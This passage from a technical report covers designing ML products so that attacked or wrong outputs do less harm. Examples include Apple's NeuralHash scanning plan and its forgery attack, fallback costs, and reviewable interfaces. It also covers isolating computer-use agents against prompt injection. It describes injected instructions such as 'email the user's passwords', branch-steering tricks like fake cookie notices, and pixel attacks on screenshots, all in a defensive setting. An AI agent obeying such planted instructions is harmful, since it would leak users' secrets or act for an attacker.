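A stored map is a useful cross-check because a sticker on a sign doesn't change it. But maps go out of date, especially around roadworks, and an attacker can choose a junction where the map is wrong. A product can also compare its own answers over time. Because physical attacks on video are unstable, Evtimov and colleagues suggest treating inconsistent answers as a possible sign of attack, though rain and shadows can also cause inconsistency.

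The position of a check also matters. In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, models often acted on other models' outputs. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to process data outside the range they were designed for. An attacker who chose that data could compromise the whole system.

Extra checks also cause more false alarms. If each of two checks wrongly flags 2% of ordinary inputs, the product will set aside between 2% and 4% of them, depending on how much the flagged inputs overlap. An attacker who only wants to cause delays can target whichever check is easier to trigger.

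### Apple's photo-matching proposal

In August 2021, Apple proposed a system that used several successive checks to find known child sexual abuse material among photos uploaded to iCloud (Apple, 2021, *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*). The system relied on a perceptual hash, a short code that should stay the same when someone resizes or crops a picture. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to reduce each photo to 128 numbers, then turned those into a 96-bit code.

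The process had four stages:

1. The phone compared each photo's code with an encrypted list of codes for known abuse images. The list included only codes that at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had supplied.
2. Apple's servers could decrypt the matches only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches.
3. The servers checked low-resolution copies of the matching photos with a second, independent hash. Apple chose it to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash.
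4. Human reviewers looked at the copies. They would disable the account and report it only if they saw abuse material.

The threshold dealt with accidental matches. Apple had found three false matches in 100 million photos, but assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. For a library of N photos, the expected number of false matches is then λ = N/1,000,000. If the matches are independent, the chance of 30 or more is approximately

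P ≈ e^(−λ) · λ^30 / 30!

For a library of a million photos, the chance of at least 30 false matches is about 1 in 10^33. It reaches Apple's limit of one in a trillion only when the library contains nearly six million photos. But false matches may not be independent, because 30 near-identical photos of one scene will have similar codes.

The odds of an accidental match don't apply when an attacker creates matches deliberately. Soon after the announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software, and others produced different-looking pictures with the same hash. According to 9to5Mac, Apple replied that the extracted version was generic and that the secret second hash and manual review would still protect users.

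Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how easy such forgeries were. They took the network from a Mac and used 20,580 dog pictures as a stand-in for the secret list. For each of 10,000 other pictures, they picked the dog picture with the closest code and altered the original to minimise

(1/96) · sum over i of max(0, −y_i · t_i) − λ · similarity

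Here t_i is +1 or −1 for each bit of the target code, and y_i is the number whose sign determines the altered picture's bit. The first term is zero once every bit matches the target. The second term, in which λ is now a chosen weight, favours pictures that still look like the original. The attack succeeded on 90.8% of the pictures. The largest change to any colour value in a picture averaged about 40 of 255 steps, so some pictures had visible patches of colour.

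An attacker could test each forgery on their own copy of NeuralHash and send only the successful ones, so the 30-match threshold would offer little protection. But they would need some real codes from the list, and the best way to get these would be to compute them from actual abuse images. An attacker with only a few codes would also have fewer close targets than Struppek and colleagues had.

Their experiment covered only NeuralHash. An innocent person would be reported only if the forgeries also passed the second hash and convinced a reviewer. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* points out that the second hash helps only if pictures that share a NeuralHash code are unlikely to match under the second hash too. Apple published no figures on this. A reviewer would probably recognise a harmless photo, but forgeries sent to many people could still create far more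 work than the reviewers could handle.

Requiring every stage to agree also makes detection easier to evade, because someone hiding abuse images needs to defeat only one stage. Struppek and colleagues could prevent matches as well as force them. Turning off iCloud Photos was an even simpler way to avoid detection.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reports that the company concluded it couldn't build the system without endangering users' security and privacy. Its reasons included new openings for attackers and the risk that scanning would spread to other content, which a better hash would not have solved. After images of their abuse circulated on iCloud, victims later sued Apple for failing to scan. A US judge dismissed the case in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child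 sexual abuse material on iCloud*, but Apple still faced a similar suit from West Virginia.

### What to do when the checks disagree

A fallback has its own drawbacks, and anyone who can make the system uncertain can trigger them. The table gives an example of each main type.

| Fallback | Example | Cost of triggering it | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | A delivery robot halts when its sensors disagree | Delay, and danger if it halts in traffic | Trigger stops to block a road or trap a vehicle |
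| Simpler rule | A car uses the speed limit on its map | Less accurate answers | Find a case that the rule gets wrong |
| Slower check | A mail service runs every scanner on an uncertain file | Computing time and late delivery | Send enough uncertain files to use up the scanners' capacity |
| Manual route | An insurer sends a claim to an investigator | Staff time | Flood the queue, or prepare a claim that will convince the investigator |

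Suppose the model has a probability q of being wrong, an error would do damage D, and the fallback prevents a share s of that damage. The fallback is worth its cost, c, when

q · s · D > c

If q is 5%, s is 80% and D is $200, the fallback saves $8 on average, so a $2 check is worthwhile. An attacker can change this calculation by sending harmless inputs that the system treats as uncertain. Each one costs the company $2 to check and may cost the attacker almost nothing. Evtimov and colleagues recommend defences that cost an attacker far more than they cost the defender.

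An attacker can greatly increase the load on a slower check. Suppose a mail service receives a million files a day and sends the 1% it can't classify confidently to scanners that take two seconds per file, which uses 5.6 hours of computing time. If an attacker adds 100,000 such files, the total rises to 61 hours. A limit for each sender would help, unless the attacker controls many accounts.

Stopping a vehicle is not always safe. Evtimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which projected images of signs, pedestrians and lane markings made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane. A simple rule can also be predictable enough to evade. Nasr and colleagues showed this by removing ".pdf" from the name of the file they sent through Gmail.

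A system can also lock out a sender after several wrong inputs, as Evtimov and colleagues suggest, by no longer processing their inputs or revealing answers. This helps because attacks seldom work the first time. In the earlier example of 50 attempts, a lockout after five would cut the chance of harm from 84% to 17%. But if the system can't identify senders reliably, an attacker could use lockouts to shut out other people, and lockouts don't apply to inputs such as road signs read by a car.

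### Interfaces that leave the user room to act

In his work on failure-resistant interaction, Yakura gives users cues and leaves the interpretation to them. An early system for executive coaches, who study how their clients behave in conversation, interpreted the behaviour automatically, but its interpretations often contradicted those of skilled coaches. Its replacement only marked sudden changes in a client's nonverbal behaviour, which expert coaches found useful. Yakura took a similar approach to malware, highlighting a program's characteristic behaviours instead of giving a verdict.

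This could limit the harm from a wrong answer because the system gives the user no final answer to accept. But the user still depends on the model to choose the cues, and an attacker might be able to hide the one that matters. Yakura reports no tests of this.

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman and Kummerfeld, 2024) focuses on what users need before they can recover from an error. They must notice that the system has made a choice and have enough context to judge it. One example is a search for how a mother's age affects the chance of having twins. The search engine gave rates of 5% to 7% for women over 35. The source page showed that these figures were for women in fertility treatment, and that younger women in treatment had an even higher rate. The search results omitted both facts, so users saw no sign of a problem.

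Their preferred alternative to an automatic summary shows the whole document with the less important words in lighter grey, so readers can skim the dark words and still see the rest. In user studies, readers answered questions faster and more accurately this way than with ordinary text. An earlier version let readers hide the faint words completely, but then they couldn't notice a bad choice of words to hide. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) tried the same approach with legal experts, using prototypes that only retrieve existing text and change how it looks.

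An attacker who influenced the shading could still make an important clause faint, and a hurried reader might skip it. But the clause would remain on the page, whereas a summary that omitted it would give the reader no sign that it existed.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives more general advice. It condenses 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tested against 20 products. The guidelines recommend making a system's output easy to dismiss and correct, and offering a more limited service when the system is uncertain about the user's goal. For example, an autocomplete tool might suggest several words instead of inserting one. An early draft had a separate guideline on falling back to a human, but the team found few examples of it in products and merged it into the guideline on uncertainty.

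Glassman and Kummerfeld object that easy correction doesn't help users who haven't noticed the error. Attacks strengthen this objection, since an attacker will prefer errors that users can't see. An attacker can also undermine a guideline that depends on the system's uncertainty by making the system report high confidence in a wrong answer.

These proposals suggest four practical choices for a designer:

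| Design choice | How it limits harm | How an attacker could respond | Tests on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the raw input | The user can judge the case without the model's answer | Alter the evidence that the user relies on | Some, including Yuan and colleagues' phishing study |
| Make correction cheap | The user can fix an error quickly | Choose an error that the user won't notice | None in Amershi and colleagues' study |
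| Delay actions or make them reversible | Someone has time to discover the error | Choose an action that takes effect at once | None in Glassman and Kummerfeld's paper |
| Ask for confirmation under a fixed policy | The model can't decide to skip the question | Keep each action just outside the policy | None in Yakura's work |

Keeping the raw input lets people check whether a classifier was wrong. Apple's 2021 document proposed a feature in Messages that would warn children about sexually explicit pictures and notify the parents if a child under 13 chose to view one. An attacker could send a harmless picture that the classifier would mistake for an explicit one, but the child's phone would keep the picture, so the parents could look at it and see that the alarm was false.

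Delays help most when people are likely to discover the error in time. If customers find half of all fraudulent transfers within a day, a bank that holds every transfer for a day could prevent up to half the losses, but it would also delay every genuine transfer. The bank might hold only payments to new recipients, which would give an attacker a reason to look for a way to use an existing recipient.

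### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent can turn a wrong answer into an action before the user sees it. One way to reduce the danger is to keep everything on the screen away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that use a computer through screenshots, by adapting a security design called CaMeL. It works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan before the agent looks at the screen. The plan includes branches for things that might appear, such as a cookie notice.
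2. A separate perception model looks at the screen. It can only supply information that the plan asks for, such as the position of a button or whether a login page is open.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan, using this information to choose between the branches.

A web page that contains the instruction "email the user's passwords to this address" can't add that step to the plan, because the planner never reads the page. This guarantee comes from the system's structure, so it doesn't depend on any model detecting the attack.

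The restriction makes planning much harder. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for agents that use simple text-based tools. Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the tasks that the benchmark can check automatically.

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with isolation | Tasks solved, out of those 109 |
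|---|---|
| One attempt | 31 (28%) |
| At least one success in three attempts | 57 (52%) |
| At least one success in five attempts | 62 (57%) |

Foerster and colleagues' figure of 57% therefore applies only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Failed attempts may also do damage, so an agent can't safely try five times to pay a bill. The undefended agent was limited to 15 steps per task and solved far fewer tasks than the same model does with 50, so isolation may reduce the number of tasks solved by more than this comparison shows. However, the results depended mainly on the planning model, and newer models should plan better. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the undefended agent.

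*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that no type of defence did well on all four of robustness, coverage, cost and ease of scaling, and that stronger protection consistently took more time and tokens.

Isolation prevents an attacker from adding a step to the plan, but the attacker can still mislead the perception model about where to click or which branch to take. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they made an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The plan included a step to close any such notice, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In another, they altered an advertisement's pixels to make the model return the wrong position for the element it was looking for.

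One cross-check compared the screenshot with the page's code. It stopped the fake cookie notice in one type of banner but failed in another, where the attacker could also control the relevant code. The other used a second model to check the first one's answer, but it didn't stop the pixel attack, even with settings strict enough to cause many false alarms. Both checks relied partly on material the attacker had supplied, so they weren't independent of the attack.

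Clicks are hard to restrict because the same instruction can change a quantity or complete a purchase, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Ran and Zhao's altered screenshots exploited this. A policy such as "never pay a new recipient" is easier to enforce when the agent has to make payments through a separate function that takes the recipient and amount as inputs.

*The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice of functions matters. The researchers gave agents access to web services with 44 known security flaws. Between 39% and 95% of the flaws remained exploitable, depending on the interface design, while changing the agent made a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points. Some of the stricter interfaces also prevented legitimate tasks. The attacker in this study was a dishonest user, so the results don't show how well the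 same limits would work against an altered web page. But removing a function prevents the agent from misusing it in either case.

Many agents require the user to confirm actions that the model classifies as risky. This control is weak under attack because the same altered input that leads the model to choose the wrong button can also lead it to classify the action as routine. Glassman and Kummerfeld make the general point that a system can be confidently wrong about its own mistakes, so users can't rely on it to flag them.

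A fixed policy avoids the problem by requiring confirmation for every payment, deletion or message to a new contact, whatever the model's estimate of the risk. The program that carries out the action should enforce the policy and show the user the recipient and amount supplied by the bank or shop, since a summary by the agent could repeat the attacker's version. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 20 are payments, the user will see 20 payment prompts. Requiring confirmation for every click would offer little protection, because people soon learn to press "confirm" without reading.

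### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has similar requirements for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring and credit decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. For most remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

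Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and names adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must, where appropriate, try to prevent, detect and respond to. It sets no minimum robust accuracy, and a developer could comply partly through measures outside the model.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to cars, but the EU must take the same requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI.

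### Redesigning a sign-reading driver aid

Consider an invented driver aid that reads road signs with one camera, shows the result and adjusts the car's cruising speed to match. Someone puts a moth-like patch on a STOP sign, and the aid reads it as "Speed Limit 80". A designer could limit the harm in six steps:

1. **Restrict what a reading can do.** The aid may slow the car gently, but only the driver can raise the cruising speed, however confident the model is. A false "80" can then no longer make the car accelerate. A false "20" can still slow it, so the designer also limits how hard the aid can brake.
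2. **Add a map.** The aid compares each reading with the speed limits and STOP signs on a stored map. The patch can't change the map, although the map may be wrong.
3. **Wait for consistent readings.** Since many cars remember signs after they pass out of view, one bad frame could have a lasting effect. The aid stores a sign only after several matching views, and lets a later, clearer view replace it.
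4. **Choose a mild fallback.** If the camera and map disagree, the aid keeps to the lower speed and sounds a warning. It doesn't make an emergency stop, which would let anyone with a printed sign halt traffic.
5. **Direct the driver to the raw input.** Here the raw input is the sign itself, so the warning is "Check sign ahead", without a confidence percentage. A photograph on the screen would draw the driver's eyes away from the road.
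6. **Make correction cheap.** One button on the steering wheel cancels a reading and saves the picture and location. When several cars report the same sign, the manufacturer can ask the road authority to inspect it.

As a hypothetical example of how much this might help, suppose 1,000 cars pass the altered sign and the model misreads it in 500 of them. If 20% of those 500 drivers also miss the sign with the original aid, 100 cars fail to stop.

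Suppose the map in the new design includes 90% of STOP signs. It would contradict the model in 450 of the 500 cars, and those drivers would hear a warning. If 5% of them still miss the sign, about 23 cars fail to stop. Of the 50 cars that give no warning, 10 fail to stop. The total falls from 100 to about 33.

That calculation assumes the sign is chosen at random. A saboteur who knows about the map could choose a junction whose STOP sign is missing from it. None of the 500 drivers would then get a warning, and 100 cars would again fail to stop, though the aid would no longer accelerate them towards the junction. The designer therefore needs to test the complete aid with real drivers at the junctions an attacker would choose, and count both the cars that fail to stop and the signs the model misreads.
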